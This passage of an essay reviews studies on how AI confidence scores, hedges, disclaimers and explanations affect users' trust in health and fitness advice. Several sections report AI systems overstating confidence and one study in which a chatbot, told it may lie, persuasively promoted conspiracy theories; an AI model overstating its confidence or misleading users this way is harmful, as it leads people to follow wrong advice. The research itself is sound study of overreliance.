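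The ordinary questions also made the confident errors more surprising. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the AI calibrated on these questions, but every ordinary answer marked above 55% was right, which is better than the scores implied. Participants could judge about 91% of the ordinary answers correctly by accepting everything marked 45% or higher. Because the scores were such a reliable guide on these questions, the confident errors may have damaged trust more than they would in an app whose confident advice occasionally fails.

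Distrust also spread to other subjects. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one subject, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A runner whose app was confidently wrong about her shin might also doubt its advice on carbohydrates. Her doubt would be reasonable if the same model produced both, but less so if the carbohydrate advice came from a published guideline.

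Errors reduce reliance even when the AI states no confidence. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. So the extra errors in the betting experiment probably explain some of the drop in trust there.

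Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to do more harm than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. If surprise alone made an error harmful, the gap should have been clearer. A wrong answer given as "95% sure" is also surprising, but unlike a failure on an easy diagram, it includes a false claim about how reliable the adviser is.

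### When nobody notices the overconfidence

A confident error can reduce trust more than a hedged one only if the user finds out about it. Until then, overconfidence makes people rely on the AI more. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI's choice and confidence score, and chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

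Participants practised on ten photographs without learning the answers. Only 26% of those using the overconfident AI then recognized that it was overconfident. Most thought its scores were about right, and they trusted it about as much as the other groups trusted theirs. On the next 30 photographs, misuse, the researchers' measure of accepting wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. The overconfident AI improved participants' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, and the well-calibrated one improved it by 11.9.

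An AI that understated its confidence also helped less, improving accuracy by only 6.5 points, because participants rejected more of its correct advice. An app therefore can't make its users safer simply by marking everything "60% sure".

The researchers repeated the experiment with another 126 people and gave them much more help. They told participants before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned the correct answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. The results for the overconfident AI changed considerably:

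| | Overconfident AI, no help | Overconfident AI, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who recognized the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Trust in the AI's predictions | 5.22 | 4.42 |
| Misuse (accepting wrong advice) | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse (rejecting right advice) | 73% | 80% |
| Improvement in accuracy | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Participants trusted the AI less after discovering that it was overconfident, which is consistent with the argument. But they lost trust in its predictions as well as its confidence scores, although the predictions were still right 70% of the time. Some of their overtrust became undertrust, and their decisions didn't clearly improve.

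The warning probably affected trust more than the feedback did. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time, so ten practice photographs couldn't reliably show that an AI had overstated its accuracy by ten points. The underconfident AI also lost as much trust as the overconfident one when participants received help. Li and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that people distrust an AI after being told it is badly calibrated than that confident errors are especially damaging.

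Fitness apps usually lack such warnings, and their users get worse feedback than people looking at photographs. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, people matched their reliance to an adviser's quality only when they learned the right answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate.

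Confidence can also discourage people from looking for feedback. In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave some participants free feedback on their adviser, let others buy it, and gave the rest none. With free feedback, people again gave the confidently wrong adviser the lowest rating. Without feedback, they rated confident advisers higher than hesitant ones (3.54 to 3.20) and moved much further towards their advice (93% of the way, compared with 60%). The adviser's accuracy made no difference, because these participants had no way to judge it.

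Participants in the third group could spend one lottery ticket to check the adviser's accuracy on a photograph, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. With a hesitant adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, but only 35% did so with a confident one. People were therefore less likely to check when finding an error would have been most informative. A runner who sees "95% sure" may likewise feel less need to ask a physiotherapist, and if the run goes well, she may never learn that it was a bad idea.

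If few users find out when the advice was wrong, an app that overstates its confidence may gain more reliance than it loses when someone catches an error. This gives companies an incentive to overstate confidence, even though users suffer the effects of the errors that nobody catches.

None of these experiments tested fitness advice. A direct test would randomly assign exercisers to receive the same unsuitable session with either a confident or a hedged recommendation, tell them afterward that it was unsuitable, and then measure their trust and how they used later advice. Researchers could do this ethically by asking people to plan the session without carrying it out. The study would also need a group that received hedged advice that turned out to be right, to show how much hedging alone reduces trust.

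### Repairing trust after an error

After a user discovers an error, the app or its maker can correct it, apologize or explain. Which of these helps may depend on what she thinks went wrong. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) draws on research that separates failures of competence from failures of integrity. A confident error can look like either, since the user doesn't know whether the app misjudged its own accuracy or its maker chose to exaggerate.

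Their experiment is unusually close to wellness coaching. They had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and passed on health misconceptions, namely that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Later, Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the mistake.

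All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but they had different effects on Drew's reputation. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise showed a similar gap.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility, which goes further than their evidence. They had no group in which Drew made no mistake, and they didn't ask participants how much they trusted Drew beforehand. The experiment shows that participants trusted Drew more after it corrected itself than after an outside correction, but some who saw it correct itself said their trust had not fully recovered. The reported statistics imply that the comparison included only 102 of the 120 participants. Drew didn't vary in how sure it sounded, so the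 results can't show whether trust is harder to repair after a confident error than after a hedged one.

It makes some sense to trust an adviser more when it corrects itself. A confident error casts doubt on whether the adviser knows its limits, and catching the error is evidence that it sometimes does. But Drew's correction was scripted, and participants had no evidence that its other health claims were any better. If an app corrects itself politely without becoming more accurate, the extra trust may be overtrust.

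Friendliness could damage trust further when someone else exposed the error. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group suspected Drew of "being super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". That person was judging Drew's integrity, so a better-informed answer about sleep would not have helped much. A friendly coaching app may run the same risk.

Apologies are harder to assess, because researchers often ask which apology people like. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. Some apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", some expressed sympathy and some explained what had gone wrong. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy when the chatbot had given a woman stereotyped career advice, and had no clear preference when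 it had invented a citation.

In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, people expected to trust the chatbot more next time if it had got a booking time wrong than if it had made up a source or given biased advice. The made-up source included a journal reference and page numbers, so it resembles a confident error more closely than the booking mistake does. But the experiment didn't vary confidence separately. Every conversation also ended with a successful fix and a satisfied user, so the experiment can't show whether any apology restored trust.

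The chatbot's explanation of the booking error was also more useful than its explanation of the citation error. For the booking, it said it hadn't accounted for the time difference, so a user would know when to be careful in future. For the citation, it said it generates text from patterns without checking it, which applies to nearly everything it writes. A runner would learn more from "I didn't know about your stress fracture" than from a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

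According to *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it make a mistake, but trusted and relied on it more if they knew why it might err. The added reliance helps if the aid is still better than the person using it. If it isn't, the explanation may lead her to keep following bad advice.

Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after several failures. Showing that the system had improved, however, could raise trust above its original level. For a running app, that might mean prompting the runner to list old injuries before it writes the next plan, and lowering its confidence when the runner doesn't answer.

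An apology also won't preserve trust in an app that keeps overstating its confidence. In the Bayesian example, the runner was 33% sure that her app was calibrated after its first wrong "95% sure". If the app apologizes, marks the next run "95% sure" and is wrong again, that probability falls to about 6%.

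## How hedges, probabilities and disclaimers change trust

A coaching app that advises a 12 km run can hedge in words ("I'm not sure your shin is ready") or with a number or range ("60% sure", "8 to 12 km"). It can also put a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" under every conversation.

In several experiments, hedges made people more careful with an AI's advice, while short disclaimers had very little effect. But the extra care is useful only if people apply it to advice that is likely to be wrong.

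### Why a hedge must track accuracy

Suppose an app makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. It hedges 25 of the 100, and 15 of those 25 are wrong:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not hedged | 5 | 70 | 75 |

A runner who follows all 100 recommendations makes 20 errors. If she follows only the 75 unhedged ones, she makes 5 errors and misses 10 good recommendations. Following only the unhedged ones is somewhat better if an error is about as bad as a missed opportunity, and much better if the error is a running injury.

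This works only because most of the hedges fall on wrong advice. If the app placed its 25 hedges at random, about 5 would fall on wrong recommendations and 20 on right ones. A runner who followed only the other 75 would make 15 errors and miss 20 good recommendations. If the app hedged all 100, she would have no way to choose between them. She could follow everything and make 20 errors, or ignore everything and miss 80 good recommendations.

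Chatbots don't yet hedge reliably. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites Yona and colleagues' finding that phrases such as "probably" often fail to match a model's internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes one study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were, and another in which they were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A worried runner with bad pain might therefore hear less about the odds than someone asking out of curiosity. Eikema and colleagues had some success fine-tuning models to hedge more accurately.

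### The "I'm not sure" experiment

In the best-known test of hedges expressed in words, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had copied from Microsoft's Copilot. It answered four of the eight questions correctly.

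For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. It was either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Here are the results for each group:

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to depend on the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
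| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |

Only the first-person hedges made a clear difference. They made people less willing to depend on the AI but barely changed how people rated its ability and honesty, with an average rating of 3.86 compared with 3.90 without hedges.

Participants' explanations suggest why the wording mattered. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's own limits (21%, compared with 7% for impersonal hedges). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. If an app says "It's unclear whether your shin is ready", a runner may conclude that nobody could know, and so see no point in asking a physiotherapist.

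Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Participants' accuracy rose anyway, probably because the hedges led them to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched for information themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

But that group was about as accurate on unhedged answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%). Seeing some hedges seems to have made people more careful with all of the AI's answers. This was a good reaction to an AI that was wrong half the time, since people did best with no AI at all, but it might be a bad one if the AI were usually right.

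### Does hedging make people ignore good advice?

To some extent it does. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers separately for questions that the AI got right and questions that it got wrong. The table shows how often participants ended up with the correct answer:

| | Answer not hedged | Answer hedged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 points |
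| First-person hedge, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 points |
| Impersonal hedge, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 points |
| Impersonal hedge, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 points |

Both hedges led people to reject some right answers, but they prevented more errors than they caused. That balance depends on how often the hedged advice is wrong. If an AI is wrong only 20% of the time and hedges at random, the same changes imply that a first-person hedge would alter accuracy by

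0.2 × 8.4 − 0.8 × 3.0 = −0.7 points

and an impersonal one by −6.3 points. The objection is therefore a good one against random hedges on a fairly accurate app.

It is much weaker if the hedges are well placed. In the invented case, 60% of the hedged recommendations are wrong, and the same calculation gives a gain of 3.8 points for the first-person hedge and 4.4 for the impersonal one. On these figures, a first-person hedge is worth adding when the advice has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong, and an impersonal one when that chance is above about 43%.

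These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, weight all mistakes equally, and leave out the effect hedges seem to have had on people's use of unhedged answers. Still, they suggest that an app should leave most of its routine advice unhedged.

The strength of a hedge matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions that opened with different phrases:

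| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People who hear "I'm not sure, maybe" almost always ignore the answer, so if an app used this phrase for advice with a 60% chance of being right, users would ignore most of the correct advice. Smaller differences between phrases are less reliable. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance.

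Hedging doesn't have to reduce trust overall. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with a music recommender in which accurate confidence signals raised trust the most and did not encourage people to rely too much on the recommender, although some may still have relied on it too little.

### Words, numbers and ranges

Researchers studied hedging by doctors, scientists and governments long before chatbots gave health advice. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) review this work and conclude that health communicators can often admit uncertainty without losing trust.

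Hedges such as "might" and "could" had no effect on trust in several studies of claims about cancer, vaccines and masks. In another study, casual hedges such as "sort of" gave people a worse impression of the speaker than no hedge did, but only if those people scored lower on scientific reasoning. "May" did not have this effect. College students rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists admitted their study's limits in news articles about cancer research.

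People seem to trust a numerical range more than a vague admission of doubt. They trusted a statistic and its source less when the communicator wrote that there was "some uncertainty" around the figure than when the communicator gave a range. In a study that included estimates of the calories in food, people relied more on another person's estimate when it was a narrow range than when it was a wide range or a single number.

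This gives food apps a reason to show narrow ranges whether or not they are accurate. Suppose an app displays "600 to 680 kcal" when its estimates from photographs of similar lunches have been off by 200 kcal. The range looks more careful than "640 kcal", but it understates how wrong the estimate could be. If the app says it is 80% sure of its ranges, about 80 in 100 should contain the true figure.

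Disagreement between experts is harder to communicate. Gretton and Mastroianni cite research in which people who read conflicting findings about jogging or milk became more negative about health research in general. A chatbot that answers a question about protein with "studies disagree" may therefore make a dieter more cynical about nutrition without helping her decide what to eat. A figure that most of the studies support would probably help her more.

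Expressing uncertainty early can also reduce the loss of trust when bad news follows. Batteux and colleagues told people about a COVID-19 vaccine with either more or less certainty, then showed them evidence that it worked less well than the first message had stated. Trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first heard the uncertain version. This fits the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, in which confident errors reduced trust for a long time. The vaccine study is better evidence about hedging because it tested how people reacted to bad news after both a confident and an uncertain message.

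More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the doubtful words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

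None of the three formats improved accuracy. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step discouraged checking. People who saw them opened the AI's links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest these participants felt able to judge the answer without leaving the page. Skipping the links would be fine if the scores were accurate, but the researchers deliberately used the kind models produce now, which are often overconfident.

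Highlighting individual words may work especially poorly for fitness advice. The highlights may only reflect a choice between synonyms, and a runner who sees one red word might assume the app has checked all the others.

### A week of uncertain forecasts

Nearly all these experiments lasted less than an hour. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested hedges over several days with 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash. Their tool recommended which hours to work and forecast what the driver would earn. Like runners, drivers can have a bad day even after following a sound forecast.

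Each driver saw one of four versions. The basic one gave an average for the week, and the second gave an average for each day. The third added a range to the weekly average, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth had the same range but replaced "it is estimated that you will earn" with a statement of what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average.

| Version | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Trust during use (1 to 5) | Reliance (0 to 1) |
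|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Weekly average and range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Weekly average, range and new wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

The last two columns are statistical estimates adjusted for how the forecasts turned out. Adding the range clearly raised trust before drivers had used the tool, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. The new wording removed that gain, but drivers who saw it relied on the tool more than those with the basic version. By the end of the week, the four groups did not clearly differ in trust.

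The evidence that hedging makes people trust a tool less and use it more is weak, because each version of the tool had only about 13 drivers. Chen and colleagues counted a driver as relying on the tool if she planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey, so the score mixes reliance with engagement. Drivers using some versions may also have dropped out when they lost trust, instead of reporting low scores.

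The new wording is also an odd example of a hedge, because the original sentence already called the figure an estimate. The change mainly turned a forecast about "you" into a statement about an average driver, which may have seemed less relevant.

In interviews with seven of the drivers, three of the four who had seen an estimate given as a range said they focused somewhat on the optimistic figure, and one lost trust in the tool because he found the pessimistic figure too low to believe. A dieter whose app forecasts a loss of "0 to 2 kg this month" might likewise plan on losing 2 kg and feel cheated after losing 0.5 kg, even though the forecast was right.

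### When tentative advice still sounds sure

One recent study suggests that a chatbot's tone may hardly affect trust. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave advice about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn or a child's fever. On a 7-point scale, people trusted wrong advice about 2 points less than right advice. They generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was meant to be tentative.

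Averaging the ratings for each type of advice makes the pattern easier to see:

| Advice | Number of exchanges | "Sounds confident" (1 to 7) | "I would follow the advice" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident wording | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right, tentative wording | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong, confident wording | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong, tentative wording | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The confidence ratings varied with the quality of the advice but not with its intended tone. People may have been reluctant to rate a chatbot as confident when they thought its advice was nonsense. Another likely reason is that the tones weren't very different. An AI wrote the exchanges, and the researchers didn't check whether readers could tell the tones apart. One "tentative" answer told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which most people would find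 reassuring despite the hedge.

The study can't separate tone from content either, because Denecke and Gabarron didn't write each piece of advice in both tones. People were more willing to follow the wrong advice when it was worded tentatively (3.7 compared with 2.6). Tentative wording could make bad advice more persuasive, but the mistakes also differed. One of the confident answers described heartburn as "never dangerous", which is an easier mistake to spot than blaming a headache on eye strain. Everyone also saw the exchanges in the same order, and no clinician checked which advice was right.

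The 2-point gap is encouraging because it suggests that people notice a good deal of bad medical advice without help from tone. But between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the exchange, agreed that the wrong advice was accurate. The share was highest for the eye-strain answer.

### Why disclaimers do so little

ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no significant effect in an experiment by Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Some of the 603 participants read a one-sided ChatGPT article on economics, which favoured tax cuts for the rich, followed by the notice. Their trust in AI and the article's influence on their opinions were about the same as for people who read the article without the notice. The data only slightly favoured no effect on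 trust over a small one, so the notice may have a small effect.

A longer warning did better, but only at lowering general trust in AI. Some participants first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make false claims, yet the article still influenced them. In a second experiment, Spearing and colleagues reduced the article's influence by correcting what it said, and removed it entirely by combining the correction with the passage. A runner may similarly agree that AI is unreliable and still run the 12 km, because a general warning doesn't explain what is wrong with that particular run.

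Some people even take a disclaimer as a reason for trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts on finance, wellness and AI with a disclaimer in various positions or none at all. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. The disclaimer's position did not clearly change how much people said it influenced them. However, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when there was none, so the ratings are weak evidence.

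Denecke and Gabarron found mixed results for disclaimers. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to nearly 90% for exchanges with a disclaimer, and from 41% to nearly 90% for those without one. The medical problem probably influenced people's answers far more than the disclaimer did.

Developers have meanwhile removed many of the disclaimers from chatbots' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025, though the 2022 figure covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies, where a mistake would be most dangerous. By contrast, nearly all the exercise plans that Lee tested included warnings.

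### Explaining the risks in more detail

If a one-line notice is too vague, one remedy is to explain what can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues tried this with 500 US adults. The comparison group saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" under some example health conversations. The other groups first read cards that each named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained the problem. Some cards covered AI in general and others covered health. Some groups also learned how language models produce such mistakes.

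The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 (d = −0.45), so a randomly chosen person who had read them would trust AI less than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 62% of the time. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the mistakes arise may have lowered it a little further, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Reading about the risks didn't make people more confident about when to use AI. Their average confidence was 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the notice alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, participants often said they should verify important information but rarely said what they would check or how.

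The effect also depended on how much people knew about AI. Among those who saw only the notice, the people who understood language models least trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards reduced their trust more than other people's, bringing it closer to the level of participants who knew more. Only participants with good knowledge of AI became more confident about when to rely on it, while people who disliked effortful thinking became less confident. Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with two quiz questions, so these comparisons are fairly crude.

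The cards had no clear effect for healthy-lifestyle guidance, which includes exercise, food and sleep. Zhou and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and using an ordinary web search. The cards lowered comfort with chatbots relative to web search for medical questions (d = −0.29), but not significantly for lifestyle guidance (d = −0.11). Perhaps people see little danger in a meal plan or a jog. A modest effect on lifestyle guidance is still possible, because the range of plausible values runs from −0.30 to +0.09.

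Zhou and colleagues may be too generous when they say the cards correct overtrust. They didn't compare anyone's trust with the accuracy of the advice, so some participants may have moved from overtrust to undertrust. Participants also read the cards only once and never had to decide whether to follow a recommendation.

### What a useful hedge would contain

A hedge on a training or diet recommendation should give the user a way to reduce the doubt. In the shin example, the most useful hedge might be that the app has no information about whether the user has had a stress fracture. She can provide that information, and the app can then make a better recommendation. "I'm 60% sure" is less helpful by itself, since she can't tell whether the doubt is about her shin, the weather or the model.

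The hedge also has to fit the recommendation. Under the assumptions made earlier, she should run on a sore shin only if the chance that it is safe is above 96%. An app that displays "Run 12 km, 60% sure" reports its confidence accurately but gives bad advice, because at 60% it should recommend rest.

Advice to rest needs a different kind of hedge. If the app says "Maybe you should rest", a keen runner may take it as permission to run. The app can be firm about the action and still admit doubt about the injury: "Rest today. Your shin is probably fine, but if it isn't, running could keep you from training for six weeks." It could also say what would change the advice, such as two days without pain, and when to see a physiotherapist.

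For marathon fuelling, the app might suggest starting at 60 g of carbohydrate an hour, with a note that anything from 30 to 90 g can be reasonable and that the runner should try it on a long run and take less if she feels sick. The range is wide, but she has a starting point and a way to narrow it. For a photographed lunch, the app could show "about 640 kcal, probably 500 to 780, because I can't see how much oil you used". A range for calories burned should allow for errors in the watch's sensors.

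An app should give a percentage only if its maker has checked how often similar recommendations turned out to be right. This is hard to check because workouts and rest days give unclear feedback. Without such records, "60%" is a guess that looks like a measurement, and the app would do better to say what information is missing.

An AI fitness coach should save hedges for the recommendations that need them. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeated expressions of uncertainty affect trust over time, and the drivers in Chen and colleagues' study used the tool for only a week. But a runner who sees "I'm not sure" every morning for twelve weeks will probably stop reading it, even when her shin hurts.

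## How explanations and wording change what people do

Besides hedging, a coaching app can explain why it recommends a 12 km run and phrase the recommendation as an order, a suggestion or one of several choices. In experiments, mostly on topics other than exercise, written explanations and a friendly tone made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, often including wrong ones. The few studies of AI exercise advice didn't test whether people could tell good advice from bad.

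### What a reason lets the user check

Suppose an app tells the runner with the sore shin to rest. It could support that advice with facts about her, with general physiology, or with a comparison between rest and something else she might do:

| Type of reason | Example | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Her own data | "Your shin hurt after your last two runs, and you ran 40% further last week than the week before." | Whether the facts are right, and whether any are missing |
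| General physiology | "Bone adapts to training more slowly than the heart and lungs do." | Whether the claim is true, but not whether it applies to her shin |
| Why this and not that | "Rest instead of jogging 5 km, because even a slow run loads the shin." | Whether the app considered the option she had in mind |

Differences between explanations matter most when the advice is wrong. Suppose an app tells a runner with a shin injury to run 12 km. If it explains that she slept for eight hours and her resting heart rate is normal, she can see that the advice doesn't account for her shin. If it explains that long runs build endurance, she learns nothing about today's run, because that is true whether or not she is injured.

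Reasons, like hedges, help a user spot errors only if they track accuracy, so she must find them convincing less often when the advice is wrong. Suppose 80 of an app's 100 recommendations are right, and she follows only those whose reasons convince her. If she is convinced by 90% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, she follows 72 right and 16 wrong. About 18% of the advice she follows is then wrong, only slightly less than the 20% if she followed everything. If she is instead convinced by only 30% of the wrong recommendations, she follows 72 right and 6 wrong, and the share that is wrong falls to about 8%.

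With these invented numbers, she would be convinced more often in the first case (88 times out of 100, compared with 78) and would probably give that app a higher rating. This is why it isn't enough to ask users whether they found an explanation helpful.

### When people switch to the AI's answer

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations based on each case's data. The study asked 283 people to predict whether Portuguese university students would finish their degrees or drop out, using the students' grades, family background and finances. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw an AI's prediction and then chose again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, and participants didn't learn the correct answers during the task.

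Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw how much each fact about the student had influenced it, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. All three formats contained the same information, so the experiment did not compare different kinds of reasons.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still often rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake and accepted advice that introduced one.

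Text explanations had the largest effect on switching, multiplying the odds by about 6.5 compared with no explanation. Bar charts multiplied the odds by about 4.9, and highlights had no clear effect. An odds ratio of 6.5 would raise a 30% chance of switching to about 74%, so it doesn't mean people are 6.5 times as likely to switch. Both estimates are very imprecise, with a plausible range for text of about 2 to 22.

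Much of the effect of text came from people with no previous experience of AI, who followed it almost regardless of whether the AI was right:

| Participants and format | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| No AI experience, all formats | 51.0% | 40.2% |
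| AI experience, all formats | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Text explanations seem to have persuaded the newcomers without helping them judge the advice. Experienced users did better with text, but those who saw bar charts switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues report these breakdowns only descriptively and didn't test the differences, so some may be due to chance.

The formats also came from different rounds of the study. In the first round, people saw highlights or no explanation, and the researchers chose the AI's answers. In the second, people saw text or bar charts, and a real model produced the answers. The rounds may have differed in ways unrelated to format, such as which students the AI got wrong.

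### Many people barely read the explanation

Spillner and colleagues found by accident that participants gave the AI's explanations little attention. In the second round, they hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the plainly wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown it didn't follow it. Some may have read the instruction and thought it was a mistake, but participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of all cases.

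The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People were probably especially likely to skip it there, because they generally spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them as when it didn't. Skipping the explanation is efficient if the user's own judgement is good, but it could harm a keen runner. If she already wants to run and the app recommends a run, she is unlikely to read far enough to notice that the explanation doesn't mention her shin.

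Participants who thought for longer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to switch to it. An app could encourage this by asking a runner what she plans to do before it gives its recommendation. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people liked them less. It is unclear whether they also lead people to reject more good advice. For example, a runner who has already decided to do 12 km may stick to that plan even when the app recommends rest for a good reason.

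### Reasons for false claims

People can also find reasons for a false claim convincing. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth.

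People rated the chatbot that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against the conspiracy, and they came away with more trust in AI. Asking users whether an explanation was informative is therefore a poor way to check whether it was honest.

Conspiracy theories are very different from training plans, and no running app is instructed to lie. Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and that later corrections could undo the harm. But an app can give a runner bad reasons even if it isn't designed to deceive her. If it has no information about her shin, it can write three fluent, accurate paragraphs in favour of the 12 km run.

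The same risk appears in fact-checking. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a study by Si and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT to check claims were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about equally accurate overall. But they did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

An explanation that only persuades can still improve people's decisions if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with them. Spillner and colleagues' overall figures imply that their AI was right in about 64% of disagreements, so someone who always switched to its answer would have been right that often. Participants as a whole were right in about 55% of these cases. The newcomers who read text explanations and switched almost indiscriminately would have been right in about 58%, assuming the AI was right as often in their disagreements as it was overall.

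This argument fails when one mistake does far more harm than the other. If advice to run has a 64% chance of being right, persuading a runner with a sore shin to follow it would be harmful, because 64% is far below the 96% threshold worked out earlier. Persuading her to follow advice to rest that has the same chance of being right would do her good.

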